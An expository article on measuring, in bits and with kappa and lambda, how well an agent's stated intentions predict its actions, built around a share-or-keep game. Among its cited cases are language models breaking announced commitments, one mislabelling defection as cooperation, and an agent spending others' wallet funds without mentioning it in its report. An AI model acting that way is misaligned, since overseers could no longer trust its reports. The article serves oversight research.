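# Information-theoretic measures of whether an agent's stated intentions predict its actions

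## What it means for a stated intention to predict an action

Information-theoretic measures of stated intention express, in bits, how much an observer learns about an agent's future actions from what the agent says it will do. They come from the mathematics of communication Claude Shannon set out in 1948. By 2018 researchers were applying them to artificial agents that exchange messages while playing games.

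These measures can help people decide how far to rely on an agent's stated intentions. Suppose an engineer supervises a software agent that has just written that it will run the test suite and leave the customer database alone. She can take it at its word, watch every command, or lock the database first. The sensible choice depends on how often such statements have come true before and how much she could have guessed without them. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible errors in the reverse case, where a program forecasts what a person will do. A program that ignores the person's statements misses real changes of plan, and one that relies heavily on them overestimates how often people do what they say.

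### Terms, and a small game

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. A language-model agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives) that software connects to tools, so that some of its output runs commands, sends payments or makes moves in a game. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model in pure conversation has no strong line between acting and talking, so when it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which sentence should count as the real one. A coding agent at least takes actions that can be compared with its words. For programs that play games, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, formally distinguish environment actions, which change the state of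 the game and the rewards, from communication actions, which only reach the other players.

A game with two options keeps the arithmetic simple. In each round, an agent receives ten coins, says "share" or "keep", and then either gives half the coins to a partner or keeps all ten. The announcement is free and non-binding, which economists call "cheap talk". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had language models play games with this announce-then-act form and counted a lie whenever the action differed from the announcement. They assigned the announcements so that every model would face identical situations, whereas the agent in the share-or-keep game chooses its own.

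Four terms describe what happens in a round:

- The stated intention, S, is what the agent says, before acting, that it will do.
- The action, A, is what the agent then does, sorted into categories that the observer fixed in advance.
- The context, X, is everything else the observer could know before the action, such as the task, the payoffs, the instructions and the agent's earlier behaviour.
- An episode is one complete pass through context, statement and action. Here, one round.

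The categories must be fixed in advance because an agent can mislabel its own conduct. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language-model agents exchange messages between rounds of a cooperation game. At one point Claude described the mutual choice of Option A as cooperation, although Option A was the defecting move. A scorer who adopted Claude's labels would have recorded a defection as cooperation.

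Statements also have to be classified carefully. Zhang and colleagues had two researchers read each dialogue without seeing the decision that followed, and mark it as stating cooperation, defection or neither. Hiding the decision matters because a reader who knows that the speaker went on to defect will find hints of defection in an ambiguous sentence. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of .97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Only 646 of the 1,008 rounds in the main analysis contained a stated decision, which illustrates why S often needs a value for "said nothing" with real agents.

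### What a stated intention is not

Several other kinds of text resemble a stated intention, and studies of "saying versus doing" mix them freely.

An agent that says "sharing is better than keeping" has stated a preference but not what it will do this round. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measure how far models stray from such general preferences. In one example, they ask a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then use follow-up prompts to have it pick "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. A model that endorses the principle and then picks the stereotyped pronoun is inconsistent, but it has not contradicted a stated intention, because it never said which pronoun it would choose. Self-descriptions such as "I usually share" raise a similar problem because they cover many acts at once. When *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14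 models about their typical behaviour, they chose "explicit admission" as their way of handling their own mistakes in 96.4% of responses, but the observed frequency was 22.9%. This gap concerns self-knowledge or flattering self-description, and it does not show how accurately the same models would announce their next move.

"My partner will probably share" states a belief, not an intention. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies models that navigate text-based grid worlds, and it estimates what a model believes separately from which actions it values. Some of the failures seem to arise when the model has the relevant information but does not turn it into the right move. An observer can detect this without the model stating which move it intends to make.

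Philosophers hold that an intention is more than a belief about the future. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 definition, "choice with commitment", and adds that the agent must believe the outcome is possible. Commitment can't be observed in a transcript, so S refers only to the agent's words, and the calculation is the same whether or not the agent has anything like a commitment.

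A stated intention differs from a report ("I shared") because it comes before the action. An auditor can check a report against the record, but the report comes too late to help the person who has to decide whether to let the agent proceed.

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, comes before the action and can contain a stated intention, but it usually contains much else too. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separates the reasoning, the stated conclusion and the executed action, because reasoning mentions options that the model then rejects, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Reasoning and stated intentions can also have different audiences. In the games of Shi and colleagues, the announcement was public, while the reasoning came from the later, private stage at which the model chose its action. Shi and colleagues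 scored that reasoning separately for signs that the model knew it was departing from the announcement.

An agent's final report can omit an action that its chain of thought discusses, as happened in an incident at OpenAI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that an internal research model had to deploy programs on a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where tokens have no real value, but had no funded wallet to pay the fees. It searched 362 addresses that publicly known recovery phrases unlock, found one with enough test currency, and spent from it. In its chain of thought, the model considered whether this was ethical and decided that it was. Its report that the job was done didn't mention the spending, so an overseer who read only the report would have missed it. S records what an agent says beforehand that it will do, so neither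 the chain of thought's deliberation nor the report counts as S.

### From rounds to a joint table

Suppose an observer watches 100 rounds of the share-or-keep game and tallies each one by what the agent said and what it did.

| | Agent shared | Agent kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said "share" | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Said "keep" | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Dividing every cell by 100 gives the joint distribution p(s, a), the proportion of rounds in which statement s and action a occurred together. Lowe and colleagues build their table for communicating programs the same way, by counting the episodes in which each message accompanied each action. The row and column totals give the separate distributions of statements (60/40) and actions (50/50).

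In the top row of the table, the agent shared in 45 of the 60 rounds in which it had said "share", or 75%. In the first column, it had said "share" in 45 of the 50 rounds in which it shared, or 90%. The overseer needs the 75% because she has heard the statement and is waiting for the action. "Keep" predicts the action more reliably than "share", since the agent kept the coins in 35 of the 40 rounds in which it said so (87.5%). The match rate is the proportion of all rounds in which action and statement agreed, here 80 of 100.

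If the agent's statements were unrelated to its actions, half of the 60 "share" rounds and half of the 40 "keep" rounds would end in sharing, because the agent shares half the time overall. The table would then have 30 and 30 in the top row and 20 and 20 in the bottom row, and the match rate would still be 50%. Every measure of how well S predicts A compares the actual table with this hypothetical one in some way.

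Pooling rounds into one table assumes that they resemble one another, which is sometimes false. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies repeated announce-then-act games, including a public-goods game in which players pay into a shared pot. It reports that Claude broke its commitment in that game 100% of the time in the first round, 17% in the second and 8% in the tenth. A single table over all ten rounds would describe none of them well. Tables also grow quickly with the number of options. Some of Shi and colleagues' games let a player choose any whole number from 0 to 5, which requires 36 cells instead of four.

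### Entropy

To say how much a statement reduces uncertainty about an action, one first needs a measure of the uncertainty. Entropy is that measure, and it starts from single outcomes. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A certain outcome carries none, an outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit, and rarer outcomes carry more. The entropy of the action is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it happens:

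H(A) = Σ p(a) · log₂(1/p(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions.

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with a surprise of 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. An eight-sided die has eight outcomes with probability 1/8, each with a surprise of log₂(8) = 3 bits, so its entropy is 3 bits. If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of only 0.152 bits and tails has 3.322 bits. Tails is very surprising but seldom comes up, so the coin's entropy, which is the weighted average, is only 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

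The measure uses a logarithm because uncertainties from separate sources should add, while the numbers of possible outcomes multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The die's 3 bits correspond to three yes/no questions, starting with whether the roll is above four, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Throwing the die and the fair coin together gives 8 × 2 = 16 equally likely results, which take four questions to tell apart, three for the die and one for the coin. With base 2, the unit is one yes/no question.

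A fraction of a question is an average over many tosses. Someone learning the results of the bent coin two at a time can first ask "were both heads?" The answer is yes 81% of the time, and only a no requires further questions. With well-chosen follow-ups, this takes 1.29 questions per pair on average, or 0.645 per toss. Longer batches bring the average down towards 0.469 per toss, and no scheme of questions can get below that.

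In the share-or-keep table the agent shared in half of the rounds, so H(A) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If an agent shared in 90 of 100 rounds, an observer would have only 0.469 bits of uncertainty before hearing any statement, so there would be less for a statement to remove. With k categories of action the entropy cannot exceed log₂(k), so dividing actions into more categories raises the maximum possible uncertainty.

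Some researchers use entropy alone to measure consistency. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gave a model each moral scenario six times and computed the entropy of its choices, which ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same choice, to log(k). This measure doesn't involve a stated intention, so it cannot show whether the model would have said beforehand what it was going to choose.

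Entropy also depends only on how probable the outcomes are, not on what they mean. An agent that shares 90% of the time and an agent that keeps 90% of the time both have an entropy of 0.469 bits. Alignment, by contrast, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it want. An agent can announce a harmful act and then carry it out, so whether its statements predict its actions is a separate question from whether it is aligned.

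### Measures from psychology, economics and computer science

Psychologists have mostly used correlation to measure how well intentions predict actions, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. In the Theory of Planned Behavior, a person's intention is the immediate antecedent of the act, and questionnaires tie each item to a specific target, action, context and time. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models and cites a correlation of about .47 between intention and behaviour in people, whereas correlations between broad personality traits and behaviour rarely exceed .20. Correlation is much better suited to rating scales than to a choice between deleting a file, sending an email and waiting, because those actions have no natural order.

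People can often fail to act on their stated intentions even when they report them honestly and judge their own chances correctly. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) makes this point in response to economists, who had long tended to ignore stated intentions because of such failures. Suppose survey respondents know the exact probability that they will do something and answer "yes" when it exceeds one half. If everyone's probability is .51, everyone says yes, but only 51% follow through. On this best-case assumption, people who say yes should act at least half the time, and people who say no at most half the time. The share-or-keep agent's behavior fits both bounds, since it shared after 75% of its "share" statements and 12.5% of its "keep" statements. A yes-or-no answer cannot give tighter bounds, so Manski considers asking people for a probability instead.

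Research on communicating machines came closest to measuring in bits how well stated intentions predict actions. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates "speaker consistency" from the entropy of an agent's actions after each message and the entropy of its messages before each action. The score is highest when messages and actions match one to one. Lowe and colleagues use a simpler measure, the average reduction in uncertainty about an agent's next action once its message is known. Dividing that reduction by the initial uncertainty, H(A), gives the uncertainty coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1 and allows comparison between agents whose initial uncertainty differs.

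## Conditional entropy, mutual information and the uncertainty coefficient

Before the share-or-keep agent speaks, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about what it will do. To find how much remains afterwards, she takes the rounds that followed each statement separately, works out the entropy of the actions in them, and averages the results, weighting each statement by how often the agent made it. This average is the conditional entropy:

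H(A|S) = Σ p(s) · H(A|S = s)

H(A|S = s) is the ordinary entropy of the actions in the rounds where the agent said s. After "share" the agent shared 75% of the time, which gives 0.811 bits. After "keep" it shared 12.5% of the time, which gives 0.544 bits. It said "share" in 60% of rounds, so H(A|S) = 0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.704 bits. H(A|S) ranges from 0, when each statement determines the action, to H(A), when the statements and actions are independent.

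Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

For this agent it is 1 − 0.704 = 0.296 bits.

The same number comes out of a comparison between the actual table and the one that would result if statements and actions were unrelated:

I(S;A) = Σ p(s,a) · log₂[ p(s,a) / (p(s) · p(a)) ]

| Cell | Actual proportion | Proportion if unrelated | Contribution (bits) |
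| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said "share", shared | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.263 |
| Said "share", kept | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.150 |
| Said "keep", shared | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.100 |
| Said "keep", kept | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.283 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.296 |

Combinations that occur less often than expected by chance contribute negative amounts, but the total is never below zero. It is zero only when the two columns of proportions are identical. Swapping S and A in this formula does not change the result, so knowing either the statement or the action reduces uncertainty about the other by the same number of bits.

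The uncertainty coefficient divides the bits removed by the bits that were there to remove:

U(A|S) = I(S;A) / H(A)

Statisticians also call the uncertainty coefficient Theil's U, after the econometrician Henri Theil. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, cites pages 115–120 of a 1972 book by Theil. Signorell's *Uncertainty Coefficient*, which documents a function for the programming language R, gives the book's title as *Statistical Decomposition Analysis*. Economists also use the name "Theil's U" for a different measure, of forecast accuracy. SAS computes the entropies with natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes their unit but not U, because the unit cancels in the division.

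In the share-or-keep table H(A) is 1 bit, so U is also 0.296, which may look low for an agent that keeps its word in 80% of rounds. For an agent that says each word half the time and is equally reliable after both, U is 0.189 if it keeps its word 75% of the time, 0.278 at 80%, 0.714 at 95% and 0.919 at 99%. Such an agent has to keep its word about 89% of the time before its statements remove half of the uncertainty about its actions.

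### Three agents

Three agents play 100 rounds each. Agent 1 says "share" half the time and does what it says in 90% of rounds. Agent 2 also says "share" half the time but does the opposite of what it says in 90% of rounds. Agent 3 says "share" every time and shares in 90% of rounds.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said "share", shared | 45 | 5 | 90 |
| Said "share", kept | 5 | 45 | 10 |
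| Said "keep", shared | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Said "keep", kept | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Match rate | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Entropy of the action (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Conditional entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Uncertainty coefficient | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |

Agent 1 shares in half of all rounds, so H(A) is 1 bit. After either statement, its actions split 90/10, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The statements therefore remove 0.531 bits, or 53.1% of the uncertainty.

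Agent 2's splits are 10/90 instead of Agent 1's 90/10, and a 10/90 split has the same entropy as a 90/10 split. Every information measure is therefore the same for both agents, so a high U is not evidence that an agent is honest.

Agent 3 has the same match rate as Agent 1 but a U of 0. It says "share" in every round, whether or not it then shares, so an observer who already knows that it shares 90% of the time learns nothing from the statement. She is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty and will guess wrong in 10% of rounds, the same as an observer of Agent 1. H(A|S), rather than U, measures how unsure an observer will be when the agent acts.

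U also assumes an observer who knows the long-run frequencies from the record, and Agent 3's U of zero applies to that observer. A newcomer who doesn't know how often Agent 3 shares, but has found that similar agents usually mean what they say, could learn a good deal from its first "share".

### When the action never varies

The uncertainty coefficient U is undefined when an agent always takes the same action, because there is no uncertainty about the action for its statements to reduce. Suppose an agent says "share" in all 100 rounds and shares every time. All its statements are true, but H(A) and I(S;A) are both 0, so U is 0/0. U is also undefined for an agent that shares in all 100 rounds but says "keep" before half of them, which gives it a match rate of 50%.

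U is undefined when the action never varies, which is likely to happen with well-behaved agents. An example is a software agent that says in every test that it will leave the customer database alone, and does so. Recording its U as 0 would give it the same score as Agent 3, while a 1 would credit its statements with predictive power that the tests could not show. It is more sensible to report that the action did not vary and give the match rate.

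U is defined but fragile when an agent almost always takes the same action. Suppose an agent shares in 99 rounds and keeps the coins in one. U is 1 if it announced all 100 actions correctly, but 0 if it said "share" every time. The two cases differ by a single statement, and their match rates are 100% and 99%. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the purpose. An overseer worried about one rare and harmful act may well want a score that drops sharply when the agent fails to announce it.

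### The direction of U

Although mutual information is the same in both directions, U is not, because the denominator changes. Suppose an agent shares in half of its rounds and uses four wordings equally often. Before sharing it says either "I'll share" or "let's split it", and before keeping it says either "I'll keep it" or "it's all mine". The wordings have an entropy of 2 bits and the actions 1 bit. Each wording determines the action, so I(S;A) is 1 bit. U(A|S) is 1/1 = 1, but U(S|A) is 1/2 = 0.5, because knowing the action still leaves two equally likely wordings.

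Only U(A|S) matters to the overseer. It would be odd to give an agent a lower score for having more than one way to say the same thing, but the "speaker consistency" score does this because it also depends on the entropy of the messages.

Software can return the wrong direction without warning. SAS also gives a symmetric version, 2 · I(S;A) / (H(S) + H(A)), which is 0.667 for the four-wording agent. This version is the default in Signorell's function and in another R function, spicy's *uncertainty_coef*. In spicy, the option "row" means that the column variable predicts the row variable, so an analyst who puts statements in rows and actions in columns has to choose "column" to get U(A|S).

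The two functions also treat empty cells differently. spicy follows the usual convention that an empty cell adds nothing to the entropy, while the other function replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which changes the result slightly. Agents that always carry out their stated intentions produce empty cells, so the results differ at the top of the scale.

### Match rate, kappa and lambda

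Two older statistics cover some of the same ground as U. Cohen's kappa, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare their two readers, corrects the match rate for chance:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p is the match rate and pₑ is the match rate that the same totals would produce if statements and actions were unrelated. For Agent 1, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. For Agent 3, pₑ is 0.9, because a constant "share" matches 90% of the actions whatever the reason for them, and kappa is 0. The textbook example in Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, is nearly the same: an observer who answers "No" to everything agrees with a colleague in 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.

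Kappa and U give different results for Agent 2, whose kappa is −0.8. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa* that the chi-square statistic grows with any departure from chance, whether towards agreement or away from it. Like chi-square, mutual information and U measure association, whereas kappa measures agreement. A strongly negative kappa is valuable when comparing stated intentions with actions, because it identifies an agent that does the reverse of what it says. Bland considers only kappas between 0 and 1 useful, which is reasonable when two doctors are rating the same patients.

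Kappa requires statements and actions to share one set of categories, so the four-wording agent would have to be recoded first. Unlike U, however, kappa has a weighted version that penalises some disagreements more than others, which Cohen introduced in 1968 and Banerjee and colleagues describe. An analyst could use it to treat "said it would read the file, deleted it" as worse than "said it would read the file, read a different one".

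Lambda comes from the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal. According to a memoir of Goodman from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), they wanted an analogue for categories of R², the familiar statistic for the proportion of prediction error that a set of predictors eliminates. Goodman and Kruskal (1979), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, which reprints their papers from 1954 onwards, imagine someone who guesses the category of a randomly chosen case, with or without knowing its other classification. They credit the idea to the earlier work of Louis Guttman. In the present terms:

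λ = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀

where E₀ is the error rate of the best guess without the statement and E₁ is the error rate of the best guess with it. An observer of Agent 1 would be wrong half the time without listening and 10% of the time with listening, so lambda is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 for Agent 2, because the best guess after "share" is then "keep". U has the same construction as lambda, with bits of uncertainty in place of wrong guesses.

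Lambda can be 0 even when U is positive. Agent 4 says "share" in half the rounds and "keep" in the other half. It shares in 90% of rounds after saying "share" and in 60% after saying "keep", or 75% overall. The best guess is that it will share, with or without knowing the statement, and that guess is wrong 25% of the time. Knowing the statement doesn't reduce the error rate, so lambda is 0. Yet the agent is four times as likely to keep the coins after saying "keep" as after saying "share". H(A) is 0.811 bits and H(A|S) is 0.720 bits, so I(S;A) is 0.091 bits and U is 0.11.

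Agent 4 also shows why H(A|S) is defined as an average. A particular statement can increase an observer's uncertainty, although statements can't increase it on average. Hearing "keep" raises the uncertainty from 0.811 to 0.971 bits, because a 60/40 split is close to a coin toss, while hearing "share" lowers it to 0.469 bits.

Goodman and Kruskal knew that lambda can be 0 when the two classifications are related, but they didn't consider this a defect. They designed lambda to measure how much knowing one classification helps in guessing the other, and they wanted it to be 0 when there is no help. They also thought that every measure has a similar limitation, because a precise definition of association has to leave out some of the vague ideas that the word covers. This seems right, but an overseer is rarely making a single guess where either mistake would be equally bad.

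Suppose Agent 4's partner can take a precaution before each round. A needless precaution costs her 1 coin, and going without one when the agent keeps the pot costs her 4. If she ignores the statements, her best policy is to take the precaution every time, which costs 0.75 coins per round on average. If she takes it only when the agent says "keep", the average falls to 0.5. Using the statements cuts her losses by a third, even though lambda is 0. Their argument that a measure should fit its intended use therefore counts against lambda here.

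| | Match rate | Kappa | Lambda | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.531 |
| Agent 2 | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.531 |
| Agent 3 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 65% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.113 |

Each column suits a different question:

- Match rate: how often did the agent do what it said?
- Kappa: how far did it do what it said more often than unrelated statements and actions would have matched?
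- Lambda: what share of an observer's wrong guesses disappears when she hears the statement?
- U: what share of her uncertainty disappears, if she thinks in probabilities and not in single guesses?

None of the four scores shows that Agent 4 shares more often than it says it will: it says "share" in 50 rounds and shares in 75. Banerjee and colleagues recommend that any study of agreement begin by comparing such totals. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers make this comparison and compute whichever score they need.

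The verbal labels that researchers attach to values on one of these scales don't apply to the same values on another. One common scheme for kappa counts anything above about 0.75 as excellent, and Banerjee and colleagues note that the researchers who proposed the original cut-offs admitted they were "clearly arbitrary". Agent 1 would count as excellent by its kappa of 0.8 but might seem mediocre by its U of 0.531, although both numbers come from the same 100 rounds. Goodman and Kruskal warned in 1954 that researchers used to dismissing correlations below about .5 were liable to apply the same threshold to any other measure with a maximum of 1.

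### From bits to errors: Fano's inequality

Bits of remaining uncertainty are hard to picture, and a result by the information theorist Robert Fano turns them into a minimum rate of mistakes. Let k be the number of possible actions, let Pₑ be the probability that a predictor who knows only the statement guesses the action wrongly, and let h(Pₑ) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Then:

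H(A|S) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ · log₂(k − 1)

The reasoning uses the yes/no questions from the definition of entropy. Someone who has heard the statement and guessed the action can determine it in two steps. She first asks whether the guess was wrong, which takes at most h(Pₑ) bits on average. If it was wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, the action is one of the other k − 1, and identifying it takes at most log₂(k − 1) more bits. H(A|S) therefore can't be larger than the average total, h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(k − 1).

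With two actions, the last term is zero because log₂(1) is 0, and the inequality reduces to H(A|S) ≤ h(Pₑ). For Agent 1, H(A|S) is 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 coin, so any predictor that uses only the statement must be wrong in at least 10% of rounds. Predicting that the agent will do what it stated achieves this lower bound exactly. In other cases, the bound can be well below the error of even the best predictor. In the original share-or-keep table, H(A|S) is 0.704 bits, which gives a bound of 19.1%, while the best predictor is wrong in 20% of rounds. For Agent 4, the bound is 19.9% and the lowest achievable error is 25%.

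With only two actions, counting the errors in the table is easier than using Fano's inequality. The inequality is more useful when there are many actions, or when a paper gives a figure in bits without the counts behind it. If a software agent has eight kinds of action and its statements leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty, the inequality implies that any predictor working from the statements alone will be wrong at least 24.7% of the time. The best predictor's error rate is also at most half of H(A|S) in bits, here 75%. This range is wide, which is a good reason to publish the counts.

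The lower bound holds only for predictors that use the statement alone. An observer who also knows the payoffs or the agent's past behaviour may do better.

### Why scores from different tasks don't compare

Mutual information can't exceed H(A), so it can be higher in tasks where actions are more uncertain. For example, an agent might choose among eight equally common actions, announce one each time, and carry it out only half the time, with its other choices spread evenly over the remaining seven. Its statements would remove 0.596 bits of uncertainty about its actions, compared with 0.531 for Agent 1, which does what it says 90% of the time. Ranking the two by mutual information would therefore put the less reliable agent first.

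Dividing by H(A) reverses that order, since the eight-action agent's U is only 0.199, but it doesn't make scores comparable in general. The same U can leave an overseer with much more uncertainty about the agent's actions in one task than in another. In a two-action task with H(A) of 1 bit, a U of 0.5 leaves half a bit of uncertainty and a minimum error of 11%. In an eight-action task with H(A) of 3 bits, it leaves 1.5 bits and the minimum error of 24.7% worked out above.

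U can also change when an agent's reliability does not. For example, another agent might keep its word 90% of the time after either statement, as Agent 1 does, but say "share" in 90% of rounds instead of half. It would then share in 82% of rounds. H(A) falls to 0.680 bits, and the statements remove 0.211 bits of that uncertainty, so U drops from 0.531 to 0.310. Kappa drops from 0.8 to 0.59 and lambda from 0.8 to 0.44, while the match rate stays at 90%.

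Goodman and Kruskal found the same problem in a medical example. In both of two hospitals, treated patients had a 95.5% chance of survival and untreated patients a 25% chance. One hospital treated 88% of its patients and the other 44%, and this difference alone made lambda 0.462 in the first and 0.636 in the second. Their figures give mutual information of 0.225 and 0.418 bits, and U of 0.404 and 0.422. U differs much less between the hospitals than mutual information does, but the previous example suggests that this can't be relied on.

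The choice of categories also affects these measures. Goodman and Kruskal give a table with four rows and four columns in which each row category always goes with one column category, so U is 1. Merging neighbouring pairs of categories leaves U at 1 but halves the mutual information from 2 bits to 1. Merging the last three rows and the last three columns instead lowers U to 0.15, although the underlying cases are the same. A researcher who sorts an agent's actions into "edits a file" and "everything else" may therefore get a very different score from one who uses ten categories, even if both calculate it correctly.

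Their remedy for the hospitals was to recompute both tables as if each hospital had treated exactly half of its patients, which gives a lambda of 0.628 for both. The same adjustment works for agents. If the agent that says "share" in 90% of rounds is reweighted so that each word accounts for half of the rounds, its table becomes identical to Agent 1's and its U returns to 0.531. This is a fair way to compare how reliable two agents' words are, provided that the categories match and that the agents would be just as reliable if they used the words equally often. The adjusted score does not measure how much an observer learns in the actual rounds, which is still 0.211 bits.

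## Why a consistent liar can score as well as an honest agent

Agent 2 has the same U as Agent 1, although it usually does the opposite of what it says. An agent that always did the opposite and said each word in half of its rounds would have a U of 1, the highest possible score.

This happens because I(S;A) depends only on the proportions in the table. The words "share" and "keep" are just labels on the rows, and swapping them leaves the total unchanged. More generally, if f is any rule that replaces each statement with another and never gives two statements the same replacement, then:

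I(f(S);A) = I(S;A)

H(A) doesn't depend on the statements, so U stays the same too. Eight possible statements can be assigned to the rows of the table in 40,320 ways, and an agent would get the same score under every one.

Ignoring the ordinary meaning of statements is an advantage for some purposes. When programs invent their own signals, those signals have no established meanings, so researchers need a measure that works without them. But an engineer who reads "I will leave the customer database alone" will probably act on the ordinary meaning of the sentence long before she has seen enough episodes to discover that this agent does the opposite of what it says.

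U falls when the lying is inconsistent. An agent that tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to keep its word has a U of 0, so it ranks below one that always lies. An agent that lies in its first 50 rounds and tells the truth in the next 50 can have a U of 1 in each half but 0 over all 100 rounds.

### Cheap talk and meaning in use

Economists who study cheap talk also found that words can be informative whatever their usual meaning, if the listener knows the code. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm, Rayco, that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, Rayco considers the two equally likely, and both do better if the job suits her. It is an equilibrium for Sally to tell the truth and Rayco to believe her, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If Rayco knows the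 code, it is also an equilibrium for Sally to say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, or to say "my ability is low" when it is high and the reverse. In all three cases she gets the right job and her words carry 1 bit about her ability. Farrell and Rabin compare the reversed language to an American's experience of Greece, where "ne" means "yes".

In another equilibrium, Sally's words convey no information about her ability. Rayco ignores them and always assigns the undemanding job, which has the higher expected payoff when Rayco knows only that she is equally likely to have high or low ability. Sally then has no reason to make her words depend on her ability. Economists call this "babbling", and every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of this kind. The same English sentence can therefore carry 1 bit or none, depending on how the two sides use it. *Meaning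 in Communication Games* (2022) identifies a message's "meaning in use" with the information it conveys and the action it induces. Mutual information measures how much a message conveys in this sense, so it doesn't depend on the dictionary meaning of the words.

How much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium a better-informed speaker divides the range of what she might know into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem stands.

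Vague messages can remain credible when exact ones can't. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants Rayco's estimate of it to be as close as possible to 0.1 above the truth. If Rayco believed exact numbers, she would add 0.1 to hers. Rayco would learn to subtract 0.1, and she would then add more. Suppose instead that she can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above 0.3. Rayco's best estimate is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the estimate to be 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she has no preference. Below 0.3 she prefers to say "low", and above 0.3 she prefers "high", so she has no reason to lie. Her message carries 0.881 bits, the entropy of a 30/70 split. If she wants the estimate to be b above the truth, the same reasoning gives a dividing line of 0.5 − 2b. At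 b = 0.25 the line reaches 0, and her message can no longer convey any information.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that a fully revealing equilibrium exists when speaker and listener have identical interests, and that when their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling.

A speaker who states an intention can still choose what to do afterward, so Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of such statements. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out. If two colleagues want to have dinner together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties. A promise to work hard on a joint project has neither if each partner gains by slacking whatever the other does.

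A speaker can have reason to carry out a stated plan if others believe it, yet also want them to believe it when it is false. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes after rabbits does slightly better if the other is away hunting stag. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other to believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that nobody should believe the statement. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

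They also consider babbling an absurd prediction for Sally and Rayco, who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell (1993) built this into the theory by assuming a common language in which literal meanings are clear, so only doubts about credibility limit communication. The theory also assumes that lying carries no penalty, though it may carry one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but not lie, at the other. An engineer could move a software agent towards verifiable disclosure by blocking any command it had not announced.

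### The literal-reading loss

To separate honest agents from consistent liars, a measure must also use the literal meaning of their statements. For example, an observer could assign a probability of 0.9 to whatever action the agent states and split the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others. If the only actions are sharing and keeping, she gives sharing 0.9 and keeping 0.1 after "share", and the reverse after "keep".

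Her loss in each round is her surprise at the action, log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that she gave it. She loses 0.152 bits when the agent keeps its word and 3.322 bits when it doesn't. The average is the literal-reading loss:

L = Σ p(s,a) · log₂(1/q(a|s))

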